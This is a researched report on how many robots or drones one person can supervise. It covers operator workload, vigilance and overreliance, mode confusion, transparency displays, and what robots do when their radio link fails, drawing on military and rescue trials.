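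*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) attributes part of the older models' overestimates to neglect time, which combines how long a robot can manage alone with how long a person chooses to leave it. An operator who checks a robot every 30 seconds gains little from its ability to run alone for ten minutes, while one who leaves a weaker robot for ten minutes will come back to find it stuck. Perkins's model separates the two durations, and across three experiments it predicted the measured fan-out more accurately than the older models.

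### What happens as the fleet grows

Trials suggest that performance declines gradually as drones are added, with no sharp limit. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had six experienced drone pilots supervise simulated fleets inspecting buildings in a city centre, using headsets that displayed a three-dimensional model of the site. The pilots had seven minutes to cover as many inspection points as possible while dealing with lost satellite positioning and collision warnings. The researchers paused each session three times and asked the pilots what the drones were doing, why any had stopped and what would happen next.

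| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points inspected by the whole fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |
| Awareness of the drones' condition (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

If the only aim is to inspect buildings, 15 drones are best, although going from ten to 15 adds much less than going from five to ten. If the operator has to know which drones are in trouble, the big drop in that awareness comes between five and ten. One licensed pilot called five comfortable and ten "pushing it", and would fly 15 only in a simulator. With 15, the pilots mostly stopped trying to improve the drones' routes and reacted to alerts. Six pilots are too few to set a limit, but their results show why people may disagree about whether an operator is supervising a group of drones or has lost track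 of it.

The number of robots may also change during a mission, as some break down or another operator hands some over. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones and asked them the colour of one that had vanished. Adding or removing two drones between clips hardly affected accuracy. But after a small decrease, people tended to report a higher workload than when the number had been at the lower level all along. Sudden increases of eight or more made them less accurate. The task tested only watching, and Hunt and colleagues point out that software could do most of that, leaving the operator to assign work and handle new problems.

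### Sharing robots between operators

Two operators can each take half the robots, or both can help whichever robot needs it. Sharing the robots prevents one operator from having a queue while the other is idle. In the queueing model above, robots wait 40 seconds on average if two operators have ten each, but about 28 seconds if the operators share all 20. The calculation leaves out the time operators need to agree who will do what and to understand the situation of a robot they have not been following.

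Wang, Lewis and Chien tested sharing with 30 pairs of volunteers, who had 25 minutes to find victims in a simulated building with 24 robots. Half the pairs had to give the robots waypoints and could not keep up. On average, about eight robots received only one set of waypoints, and another four received none. The other pairs had robots that planned their own routes, so they mainly had to watch the video and rescue stuck robots. These pairs found 15.9 victims on average, compared with 12.3 for the pairs who gave waypoints.

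The improvement came from covering more ground. The pairs with self-navigating robots also left more victims unmarked when they appeared on camera, because the robots produced video faster than two people could examine it. With the driving automated, the operators were limited by how fast they could examine video instead of how fast they could steer.

Pairs of operators who shared control of all the robots found more victims than pairs who divided the robots between them. This is weaker evidence for sharing than it seems, because the pairs chose whether to share, and those whose robots planned their own routes did so more often.

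### The case for several people per robot

Part of the human's work in that experiment was to look at pictures, and the main objection to fan-out starts from this. Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke set it out in "The Safe Human-Robot Ratio", a chapter of a book on military robots edited by Barnes and Jentsch (2010). They looked for the ratio that best protects the team, bystanders and robots while still using people efficiently. To find it, they examined what each team member has to look at, and used this to decide which jobs one person could safely combine and which a machine could take over.

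Their example was urban search and rescue, which they compared with military operations in towns. Murphy restates their central point in *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies*, writing that many missions exist to let people see places they cannot go, so no advance in autonomy would remove the person. Increasing fan-out means reducing the attention each robot needs, but on these missions more attention can improve the result. Murphy cites experiments in which two responders using one robot were nine times better at finding a victim than one responder.

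Field crews also have jobs that a formula based on robot requests leaves out. When Murphy's group flew small drones at the Kilauea eruption in Hawaii in 2018, two of its three squads had a pilot, an observer who watched the aircraft and its surroundings, and a data manager. The third had no data manager. At Hurricane Michael later that year, two squads accidentally gave their drones overlapping areas, and both aircraft were in the overlap at the same height. One squad saw the other drone and broke off its mission. It was unclear whether the other squad had noticed. Neither drone was stuck or asking for help, so the danger would not have shown up as interaction time.

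Fan-out is most useful when the robots are alike, work independently and can wait safely, and when the operator's main job is to get them moving again. Ten supply vehicles on separate, familiar tracks nearly meet these conditions. *Live Document*, an online survey of human-robot interaction, describes fan-out as a guideline for designers that gives an upper bound for robots of this kind. Murphy and Burke's argument is stronger when a robot enters a house where there may be civilians, because one person has to study the video closely while another attends to the robot and the people near it. Their argument is also stronger in emergencies, when Murphy found that tired crews made mistakes with equipment they knew well.

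The survey mentions a useful compromise of asking how many people a fixed number of robots needs, and letting those people pass robots to each other as the work changes. One person might watch eight supply vehicles for most of an hour, then hand one to a colleague for ten minutes of difficult driving.

### One commander and about 100 vehicles

The largest field trial of single-person supervision came from OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme that tested swarms of small ground robots and drones at US Army urban training sites. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the last exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

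The commander directed 100 robots by choosing tactics, such as surveying a building or surrounding it, rather than controlling each robot individually. A virtual-reality headset showed the commander a model of the site. Software selected nearby vehicles with suitable equipment, turned the tactic into instructions for each one, and could replace a drone whose battery was low. The display grouped vehicles that had the same tactic. Before the mission, the team had also prepared a plan in several phases, which the commander could start as a whole or in parts.

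When an operator gives orders to groups, the fan-out formula counts groups instead of robots. If 100 robots work in ten groups, and each group needs 20 seconds of attention after every 180 seconds alone, the formula gives a limit of ten groups, which covers all 100 robots. This works only while the members of a group can deal with their own problems. If each robot also needs individual help, the limit again applies to individual robots. Perkins found that group control was necessary for large teams but made it harder for operators to see and direct any single robot.

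Adams and colleagues measured the workload of two trained commanders during their shifts. An algorithm estimated their workload by combining recordings of their mental, physical, speaking and listening effort with a separate model of visual effort. The commanders also reported their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes, according to The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*. Of the algorithm's 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2% (about 390) were in the overload range. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams said that the commanders often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and completed their missions.

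The result is good evidence that one trained person can direct a swarm of this size through group orders. It is weaker evidence of how well that person could oversee each vehicle. A commander's few minutes of overload may also come when several robots meet the enemy. Perception was easier in the exercise than it would be in combat, because printed tags that the drones' software could read stood in for enemies, civilians and explosives. The researchers belonged to the team that built the system and studied only two commanders.

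A swarm commander may also have several people helping, whom a ratio of one person to 100 robots leaves out. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes a swarm built to OFFSET's objectives, lists five roles. A commander followed the mission, and an operator turned the plan into tactics. A "swarm health engineer" monitored the network and the robots' condition, and could take charge of individual robots at the operator's request. A field officer and support staff looked after the vehicles on the ground.

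Later software extends the idea of group orders, so far in simulation. In *HECTOR* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), one operator set, cancelled and reprioritised missions for 80 simulated robots, which formed teams and divided the work among themselves. The robots completed 30 tasks made up of 450 smaller ones.

### Supervising robots underground

DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, a competition to search tunnels, caves and underground structures, allowed each team only one person to supervise its robots. Radio signals travel badly underground, so robots could be out of contact for part of the search. Researchers later adapted the competition for 16 missions, totaling ten hours, with several types of real robots. The robots had to find objects such as climbing rope, drills and mannequins representing survivors. In some missions an operator could direct the robots, while in others they worked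 without human input.

With an operator, the robots found more objects, travelled further, covered more new ground and went longer between safety-related events. They spent 70% of the mission time in a "directed autonomy" mode, in which a person gave direction but the robots still did much of the work. The teams with an operator found their first object sooner but were slower to respond to incoming information. The waiting-time formula would predict this delay, because a report that needs a person's judgement has to wait until the person gets to it.

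### Drones that fly with fighter pilots

The US Air Force faces a harder version of the problem with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters. It has ordered two designs, the FQ-42 and FQ-44, into production and wants at least 500 aircraft by 2032. F-22 pilots are due to be the first to control them from the air. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that proposed ratios range from three to eight drones per crewed fighter, but that it is unclear how many the Air Force now expects one person to manage.

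Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, warned on 1 December 2026 that "we risk drowning people in the data" once all the aircraft and sensors are connected. Cropsey said operators in general already had more mental work than they could handle in real time, and that decisions about where to send the drones and what to shoot would have to become largely intuitive. Cropsey also wants crews to make their mistakes in simulators before trying the same things in the air.

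A fighter pilot has less time for supervision than an operator at a desk. Suppose flying and fighting take 60% of the pilot's time, and each drone needs 20 seconds of help after every 180 seconds alone. Each drone then takes 10% of the pilot's time, so the remaining 40% is enough for at most four drones, even if their requests never coincide. To supervise eight, the pilot would need drones that required 20 seconds of help only once every 400 seconds and could safely wait if two of them needed help during a dogfight.

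## Why operators miss problems and take over badly

An operator who has time for every robot can still miss one that is in trouble. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, aircraft waited far longer for an idle operator than for a busy one.

Suppose a supply robot has driven by itself for fifty minutes without a fault. With nothing to do for so long, the minder has started thinking about something else. The robot's estimate of its position begins to drift, and the minder doesn't notice its track on the map bending slowly away from the road. When the minder next looks properly, the robot is standing against a hedge. The minder still pictures it on the road, assumes that something has blocked the way, and hurriedly sends it round to the left, where there is a ditch.

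Operators can miss problems or take over badly for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. A louder alarm would help an operator whose attention has drifted, but not one who hears the alarm and misunderstands what the robot is doing.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

Researchers describe a person in this position as "out of the loop". Endsley and Kiris wrote in 1995 that people who have been watching automation are slow to resume manual control when it fails. The US Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), which came from Endsley's office when she was the service's chief scientist, distinguishes two delays. People take time to notice that something is wrong, then more time to work out what it is.

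The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), drawing on Endsley and Kiris and later work, attributes missed problems and bad takeovers to poor monitoring, displays that give too little feedback, and low engagement. Even an attentive operator can have low engagement, because people take in information more passively when they watch a computer make choices than when they make the choices themselves.

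In the 2000 lecture *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, Endsley reported tests of ten ways to divide a task between a person and a computer. People recovered most slowly from a failure when they had queued tasks for the computer in advance. A list of waypoints is such a queue, so even a robot with modest autonomy may leave its operator poorly prepared to take over.

Better automation can make the operator worse at catching the remaining faults. Suppose a robot has 20 faults a month and its operator catches 80% of them, missing four. New software cuts the faults to five, but the operator now expects no trouble and catches only 40%, missing three. The software has cut faults by 75% but missed faults by only 25%.

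*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes mixed evidence on whether a medium level of automation keeps people involved, as designers have hoped. The National Academies concluded that medium levels improve awareness compared with full automation, but generally not enough to solve the problem.

### Declining vigilance

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for a rare signal, declines partly because watching is hard work. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) reports that staying vigilant takes a lot of mental effort, and that the decline over time fits the theory that people have a limited supply of attention. The US Air Force warns that the decline can begin after as little as 30 minutes.

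People's minds also wander. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) cites studies in which people spent 24% to 60% of their time thinking about something other than the task. In one simulator experiment, Casner and Schooler interrupted pilots during the approach to an airport to ask what was on their minds. The pilots were more likely to be thinking about unrelated matters when they had more automation and nothing to do, although they could have used the time to plan ahead.

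The main argument for rotating operators is that their vigilance soon falls, but each handover puts someone in charge who has not been following the robot. With half-hour shifts, a mission as long as the 12-hour casualty rescue near Pokrovsk would require 23 handovers.

Another remedy is to check that the operator is awake. Railways have long used pedals or buttons that drivers must press at intervals. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) reports that drivers learn to respond automatically and can keep responding correctly after losing track of what is happening around them. An alert about the robot's condition, like those in Jiang's outdoor trial, is more useful because it shows the operator where to look.

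### Overreliance

An operator who relies too much on automation may be alert but looking elsewhere, because the automation has usually been right. Gouraud and colleagues describe a 1993 flight simulation in which Parasuraman and colleagues demonstrated this. People who checked the engine readings themselves detected over 70% of the faults. Their detection rate fell substantially when software did the checking and they had to watch for its failures while steering and managing fuel, but not when watching the software was their only job. This is a problem for military supervision, because armed forces automate robots largely so that operators can do other work.

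Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports an experiment in which people made errors 65% of the time when a cockpit computer prompted them to do something wrong, even though the instruments contradicted the prompt. An operator who approves an attack only because the software proposed it makes the same kind of mistake. When the computer failed to prompt a necessary action, people missed it 41% of the time, while people without a computer missed only 3% of the same events.

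These figures suggest how reliable such an aid has to be. If people caught every event the computer announced and missed 41% of the others, the computer would have to announce about 93% of events before its users missed fewer than people working alone. This calculation ignores false prompts, which would raise the standard.

One remedy is to have the computer comment after the operator has decided. The US Air Force reports that aids that point out flaws in a person's plan work much better than aids that recommend one, because the person has already thought about the problem. The supply robot's operator would draw a route, and the software would then flag the ditch.

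Another remedy is to give operators regular periods of manual control. According to the National Academies, studies have found that mixing manual and automated periods can keep operators more engaged during the manual periods, improve joint performance and preserve skills. A unit could have its operators drive one easy stretch of each supply run by hand, although this would use up some of the time automation was meant to save.

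### Mode confusion

Mode confusion arises when the same command has different effects in different modes and the operator is wrong about which mode is active. With the Idaho laboratory's robots, for example, an operator who forgot about a change from teleoperation to the mode with hints could let go of the stick to stop the robot, and it would drive away instead.

In 1992 an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg had a fatal crash. According to Endsley, the crew may have made a mode error, entering a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute instead of a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. At a typical approach speed of 140 knots, 3.3 degrees is about 800 feet a minute, so the error would have made the aircraft descend about four times as fast as intended. Gouraud and colleagues note that the unit appeared on the selection button but not on the display.

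Automation can also change mode without the crew noticing. The crew of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 were concentrating on a warning light when the autopilot disengaged, and the aircraft slowly descended until it crashed. Such accidents prove that mode confusion can kill, but we can't tell from them how often it happens on flights that end safely. The US Air Force says that even highly trained pilots have not fully understood all the modes of their navigation systems.

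The display can help by showing the current mode beside the value it affects and by making any change easy to notice. Robot designers can also limit the number of modes, which makes training easier.

#### Automation that varies with workload

Adaptive automation takes over tasks when the operator is overloaded and returns them when the workload is low. The trigger may be a critical event, a drop in the operator's performance or a physiological measurement. The National Academies cite experiments in which this switching reduced workload and improved performance. A US Air Force system that takes control of a fighter jet about to hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot, has saved several lives, though it may also encourage complacency.

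Operators can miss an automatic change of mode. Letting them decide when to use the automation makes changes easier to anticipate. Gloria Calhoun's 2021 review, which the National Academies cite, found that operator control generally gave better performance and lower workload than automatic switching, but from a limited number of studies. Operator control can also fail when the operator needs help most, because turning automation on during a busy period adds to the workload, according to findings Endsley cited in the 2000 lecture. A reasonable compromise would be to let the operator choose in advance which tasks the software may take over, and when.

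### Lost situation awareness

Situation awareness has three levels: perceiving what is around the robot, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. An operator can keep the first level but lose the higher ones, as the crew of a Boeing 757 did before crashing near Cali, Colombia, in 1995.

In Endsley's account, the crew meant to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo, marked R on their map, and entered "R" into the flight computer. In the computer's database, R stood for a different beacon, near Bogotá, so the aircraft turned away from its route. The crew took more than a minute to notice, then spent several more trying to work out what had happened. They then turned back towards Cali, still descending. They knew their altitude, but nothing indicated that they knew how close the ground was. Their display showed the route clearly from above but not the height of the terrain.

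They corrected the problem they had found but missed a worse one that had developed in the meantime. A robot operator could similarly steer a vehicle back to its track without noticing that the delay has drained its battery.

Automating a task can reduce the operator's awareness even when it improves the result. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes an experiment by Marquez and Cummings in which people who used an automatically proposed path performed better than those who chose their own, but knew significantly less about the situation. The operator of a remote vehicle also has to work out from a distance what is happening around it. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* warns that the delay this causes may be dangerous.

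Scott and colleagues designed two aids for drone operators returning from an interruption. One replays the last few moments, and the other shows a timeline with important events marked. Either could help an operator see that a robot left the road before it stopped, but an operator under fire may not have time to watch a replay.

### RoboLeader: a software assistant between operator and robots

The US Army Research Laboratory tried to reduce the supervisor's burden with RoboLeader, a software assistant that monitored several robots, suggested changes to their routes and acted when the operator gave permission. The operator also had other work, such as looking for targets in the robots' video. *An Overview of Humans and Autonomy for Military Environments* (Barnes, Chen and colleagues, 2013) summarises the first three RoboLeader experiments, all of which were simulations.

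In the first, operators with RoboLeader rerouted up to eight robots around unexpected obstacles faster than operators working by hand.

The second experiment tested an unreliable assistant, which was right 60% or 90% of the time. One version tended to raise false alarms, and another tended to miss problems. Operators were better at scanning for targets with the version prone to false alarms, although earlier research had suggested that false alarms do more harm because people stop believing them. A glance at the map was enough to check each alarm. With the version that missed problems, operators had to keep checking the map, so they knew more about the robots' positions. A designer can therefore let a robot raise more doubtful alerts if the operator can dismiss them quickly and there aren't too many.

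In the third experiment, four robots had to trap a moving vehicle. The software alone succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 96% when the operator chose the robots' end points and the software worked out how to reach them. The difference was not statistically significant. Displaying how far the robots were from the best solution had little effect, perhaps because operators could already see enough on the map.

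RoboLeader needed permission to act, and a related army-funded simulation suggests that this requirement can worsen operators' decisions. In the simulation, pedestrians crossed a robot's path, and software chose a response that was right either 60% or 90% of the time. Overall, operators made better decisions when the software acted unless they overrode it than when it waited for their consent each time. When their consent was required, they more often changed correct choices made by the software that was right 90% of the time.

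A few such changes can outweigh the errors an operator fixes. If software is right in 90 cases out of 100, and an operator corrects five of its ten mistakes but changes ten of its correct choices to wrong ones, the number of correct choices falls to 85. Operators nevertheless trusted the consent arrangement more than full automation. This evidence comes from robots driving near pedestrians, and a designer could not simply apply it to weapons, where acting before anyone objects could kill somebody.

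### Showing the robot's plan, reasons and uncertainty

Operators who doubt good advice and accept bad advice may need to know more about how the software reached it. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) describes a model of transparency developed at the Army Research Laboratory. At the lowest level, the display shows the software's plan and current actions. The next level adds the reasons for them, and the highest adds the predicted outcome, usually with some indication of uncertainty.

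Mercado and colleagues tested this in a simplified simulation of defending a base with uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. In each of 24 scenarios, eight at each level, the software offered two plans and recommended plan A. Information that arrived during the scenario favoured A in 63% of cases and B in the other 37%.

When the display added reasons, people accepted fewer bad recommendations and rejected fewer good ones. They reported more trust when the display also showed predicted outcomes. The extra information did not increase their workload or slow their responses, although earlier research had found such effects.

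A follow-up experiment by Stowers and colleagues added information about uncertainty separately. This information improved overall performance, most clearly by helping people reject wrong recommendations, but did not significantly increase trust. This is a good outcome for a military system, whose operators should trust the software less in doubtful cases.

Information about uncertainty was less useful in experiments with a small robot that accompanied an infantry squad. In one, showing the robot's reasons increased trust, but also showing its uncertainty did not. In another, showing predictions improved both awareness and trust, and showing uncertainty again gave no further benefit. Barnes and colleagues concluded that researchers still need to establish where, and in what form, such information helps.

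More detail can also make decisions worse. When RoboLeader suggested new routes for a convoy, short explanations made operators less likely to accept bad suggestions, but unnecessary information hurt their performance. For the supply robot, a warning that the bridge ahead may not bear the load would probably help more than a full list of sensor readings.

A wider review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, covered 17 studies. Nine of them measured situation awareness, and in those nine, transparency either improved it or had no effect.

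These results support showing brief reasons and predictions, but most of the benefit comes after the operator has looked at the display. According to the summary of the National Academies (2022) report, real-time transparency can significantly compensate for being out of the loop, but a later chapter adds that it helps only once the operator is paying attention to the system. People in Mercado's test had to choose between two plans in each scenario, so they already knew there was a decision to make, whereas an operator whose mind has wandered needs an alert first.

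### When novices and experts step in

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied the moment of takeover. They had 27 people watch a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels. Eleven were novices, 11 had some knowledge of robotics or AI but had not used this simulator, and five were experienced. Everyone saw the same recorded run until they stepped in, which they could do once per tunnel by placing a waypoint. The simulation then stopped, and the researchers later ran it forward to see how much ground the robot would have covered.

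The researchers built a failure into each tunnel and used the moment when the robot had been stuck for ten seconds as a reference point. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other groups, usually because the robot had paused, come close to an obstacle or returned to a place it had already visited. The other groups waited longer to see if it would recover. Waiting would be less appropriate on a road under fire, because a stationary robot is a target.

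The experienced operators also gave better directions, pointing the robot away from trouble. The others often set the waypoint at an unhelpful angle, which caused detours. In one tunnel, novices and intermediates sent the robot into a narrow passage without recognising the danger.

| Group | When they stepped in | Area covered afterwards | Average confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Early | Not significantly different from the robot alone | 7.0 |
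| Intermediate | Later | More than the robot alone | 4.2 |
| Experienced | Later | Most | 6.8 |

Novices were as confident as experienced operators, although their help made no clear difference on average and sometimes reduced the area covered. Only 19 people gave confidence ratings, so those averages are rough.

In the third tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It had no obvious difficulty until late in the run, when it chose a long passage it had already explored over a shorter new one. Only a few people noticed and corrected this, because most relied on the robot stopping as a sign of trouble, and it was still moving.

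The differences between groups are less certain than the published statistics suggest. Each of the 27 people did four runs, and the analysis appears to treat these as 108 independent observations, although one cautious person could account for four early or late interventions. Expertise explained only about 7% of the variation in timing, compared with about 30% for the choice of tunnel. Because the study had only five experienced operators, it is better evidence that the groups' habits differ than of how much they differ.

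Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help, while experienced operators were more willing to step in without being asked. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a robot could estimate its operator's skill from their behaviour, then give novices clearer prompts and interrupt experts less.

Practice in taking over might also help. Endsley recommended training pilots to recognise when to switch to a lower level of automation. The tunnel simulator could train robot operators to do the same, because it can show them what would have happened if they had waited. Jiang's group did not test whether such training works, but one novice regretted waiting too long in the first tunnel and stepped in as soon as the robot kept having difficulty in the second.

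## What the robot does when it cannot reach its operator

Even a trained operator cannot take over a robot if the radio link has failed. If the link only slows down or weakens, the effect depends on how the operator is controlling the robot. Steering suffers first because the operator needs an up-to-date picture to make each correction. A robot that follows waypoints can wait several seconds for new instructions, and one with its whole route stored on board may need none for an hour.

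### How delay affects steering

Delay here means the time a command takes to reach the vehicle plus the time the resulting picture takes to come back. In *Evaluation of a Predictor Based Framework in High-Speed Teleoperated Military UGVs*, Zheng, Brudnak and colleagues put the usual range at about 0.1 seconds to more than one second. They cite a vehicle on a 3G mobile network whose delay averaged 0.12 seconds and peaked above one second, and a satellite link between Washington and California with a delay of about 0.75 seconds. A supply robot driving at 15 kilometres an hour covers about three metres in 0.75 seconds.

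When the robot's response is delayed, an operator who turns the wheel and sees nothing happen tends to turn it further, then has to correct in the other direction. Experiments suggest that delay becomes a problem at around 0.3 seconds. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten people drive a simulated robot, and both speed and accuracy first fell significantly between 0.2 and 0.3 seconds. In *Communication Delay Thresholds for Effective Teleoperation in a Mobility System*, Lim, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested 20 drivers, who performed consistently up to 0.3 seconds. With longer delays they hit more traffic cones and strayed further from the path, although the increase in path error was not statistically significant until 0.5 seconds.

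Chen's drivers slowed down as the delay grew, while Lim's drove faster once the delay passed 0.4 seconds, apparently to finish sooner. Slowing down gives a late correction more time to work. A driver who does not adapt can lose control quite suddenly. In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, Khalil and Kwon (2026) tested a software driver that steered by delayed video in a simulated town. It completed every route when the video was 0.15 seconds late, but fewer than half when it was 0.225 seconds late, because its corrections made the car swing from side to side.

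Zheng and colleagues tested a longer delay, 0.9 seconds, on 19 people driving a simulated military truck at more than 40 kilometres an hour. The drivers took only about 5% longer to finish the track, but their average distance from the centre line rose from about 0.8 to 1.7 metres. On a track with mines along its edges, that could matter far more than the lost time. The figures leave out two volunteers who still struggled after an hour's practice. When software predicted where the truck had got to and displayed the view from there, the average distance fell to about 1.2 metres. Displaying a predicted view would be harder with real video, because software cannot draw an obstacle the camera has not yet shown.

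A faster network removes only part of the delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) found that a remotely driven vehicle took up to 0.75 seconds to carry out a steering command, largely because of its own steering system. The paper considered the vehicle safe only below 20 kilometres an hour.

Waypoint control avoids most of these problems. *Towards an immersive user interface for waypoint navigation of mobile robots* (2020) cites earlier research in which greater autonomy improved performance, especially when there was a delay.

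### Weak signals and jamming

Low bandwidth also affects steering more than other kinds of control. A link that carries 20,000 bits a second is far too slow for usable live video, but it can send a 50-kilobyte photograph in 20 seconds and a list of waypoints almost at once. An operator could therefore answer the robot's question about an obstacle, but could not steer the robot around it by hand.

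Ground robots often have weak radio links because hills and buildings block their signals. Nguyen, Farrington and Pezeshkian (2004), in *Maintaining Communication Link for Tactical Ground Robots*, called the radio link the "Achilles' heel" of ground robots and said that radios fast enough to carry video work mostly when nothing stands between the antennas. More than twenty years later, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, still considered communications the most important and hardest problem, according to Antena 3's *Ucraina pregătește 25.000 de roboți de luptă pe front*. He said a robot that loses its control channel either stops or becomes uncontrollable.

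Manufacturers designed many of Ukraine's early ground robots for a control range of two to five kilometres, much shorter than today's usual supply route. Crews switch between radio, Starlink satellites, fibre-optic cable and relays on aircraft, according to War on the Rocks. Since mid-2026, Russia has also used dedicated systems to jam the frequencies that Starlink terminals use.

Jamming can block one direction of a radio link while the other still works. A jammer drowns out a signal at the receiver, and a robot near the front is usually closer to the enemy's jammers than its operator is. The operator may therefore receive the robot's request for help, but the robot may never receive the answer.

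### Stop, return or carry on

The robot's software first has to determine whether the link to the operator is lost. If the software reacts to every brief dropout, the robot will keep interrupting its mission. If the software waits a minute, a robot moving at 15 kilometres an hour will travel 250 metres, perhaps further into the area without signal.

Stopping needs the least preparation, because the robot has to store only a time limit and instructions for shutting down safely. This is reasonable in a warehouse, but a robot that stops on an open road is a target. UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission* describes even moving robots as easy targets, because they are slow and mostly cross open ground, and mentions a Ukrainian platoon commander's concern about the cost when three or four are destroyed in a week. The operator may also have to move to restore the signal, as the patent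 *Method for automatic recovery of lost communications for unmanned ground robots* points out, and may walk into danger. It would be better for the robot to store the positions of nearby cover and drive there before stopping.

To return to its starting point, a robot needs a record of its route. The patent *Autonomous behaviors for a remote vehicle* describes software that saves the robot's positions and the time at each, then steers it back through them until the control signal returns. The robot also has to know where it is. In *GPS Aided Retrotraverse For Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, Murphy and Legowik had a military truck retrace its path using satellite positioning and sensors that measured its own motion. If jamming blocks the satellite signal too, only the motion sensors remain, and their errors add up. An error of 1% of the distance travelled would put a robot 50 metres off its path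 after five kilometres. The enemy may also have mined the route since the robot passed, or may follow the robot back to its crew.

Going back only to the last point of contact is quicker, but the robot has to store where it last had a good signal, and the signal may fail again as soon as it resumes the mission. In *When Good Comms Go Bad*, Ulam and Arkin showed how serious this can be. In their 2004 simulation for DARPA, two robots lost contact with each other while crossing an urban training site together.

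| Response to the lost link | Robots that reached their goal | Time to restore the link (simulation steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Both carry on | 95% | 140 |
| Both retrace their routes | 34% | 80 |
| One retraces, the other stops | 13% | 89 |
| Both head for the other's last known position | 98% | 69 |

In the simulation, robots that retraced their routes regained contact sooner than robots that carried on, but far fewer finished. Typically, two robots had lost contact by passing on opposite sides of a building. They backed up until the signal returned, then set off again and lost it at the same place. Heading for each other worked better because it brought them to the same side of the building. A robot that backs up to contact its operator should therefore ask for a new route or choose one before it sets off again. The simulation is not evidence that carrying on is usually safe, because the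 robots faced no enemy and needed no instructions.

A robot that carries on with the approved plan must store the route, a map, limits on where it may go, and conditions for abandoning the mission. The weakness is that nobody can cancel the mission. If the platoon withdraws after the link fails, the robot may deliver its ammunition to the enemy.

A robot's load and direction should affect what it does when it loses contact. In the March 2026 evacuation near Pokrovsk, commanders sent a Bizon ground robot because they had judged the route too exposed and too heavily mined for an ordinary vehicle. An FPV drone hit the robot and it briefly lost communications, but the wounded soldier survived. It is unclear what the robot did during the gap or how it regained contact, so the rescue does not show which fallback works best. The right fallback can also change within a single mission. Here, returning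 to the last point of contact would have taken an empty robot away from the front on the way out, but carried the casualty back towards it on the way home.

### A question that expires unanswered

The remaining option is for the robot to ask, wait for a set time and then decide alone. The robot needs a time limit and a default action for each kind of question, and a bad default can be worse than not asking.

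Suppose the supply robot reaches a plank bridge that may be too weak to hold it. It can take a detour through a ford, with a 5% chance of being lost. If the operator looks at a photograph and chooses between the bridge and the ford, the chance falls to 2%. But each minute the robot waits in the open adds two percentage points to the risk. Since an answer lowers the risk by three points, the robot should wait no more than 90 seconds, even if an answer is certain to come. If there is only an even chance that an answer will get through, the expected benefit halves and the limit drops to 45 seconds. With the same even chance, the robot could wait seven and a half minutes behind a wall, where each minute adds only 0.2 points.

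In one possible exchange, the robot stops, sends the photograph and asks whether it can cross, with a limit of 45 seconds for the reply. The photograph arrives after 20 seconds, and the operator answers yes 15 seconds later, but a jammer near the robot blocks the reply. At 45 seconds the question expires, and the robot heads for the ford. Three minutes later the jamming stops, and the robot receives the "yes" that the station has kept resending.

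The robot must ignore this late answer for the same reason that Fong's system discarded expired questions. One way to do this is to number each question and have the robot reject replies to closed questions. The robot should also report that it took the ford, or the operator will look for it on the far side of the bridge.

### CODE: one commander and no radio link

DARPA's Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme tested a more ambitious way for aircraft to continue a mission after losing contact. According to DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018), the aim was for several aircraft to find and engage targets under set rules of engagement, with one human mission commander supervising them all. Previously, each aircraft had needed at least one operator, and an aircraft that lost contact went back to its last programmed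 mission.

The main trials lasted three weeks at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. According to DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018), up to six real aircraft flew with up to 24 virtual ones against simulated air defences. The commander gave them objectives and supervised them at first. The organisers then cut off their communications and satellite navigation for long periods. The aircraft kept to what DARPA called the "mission plan intent", dividing the work among themselves and engaging both planned targets and others that appeared during the mission.

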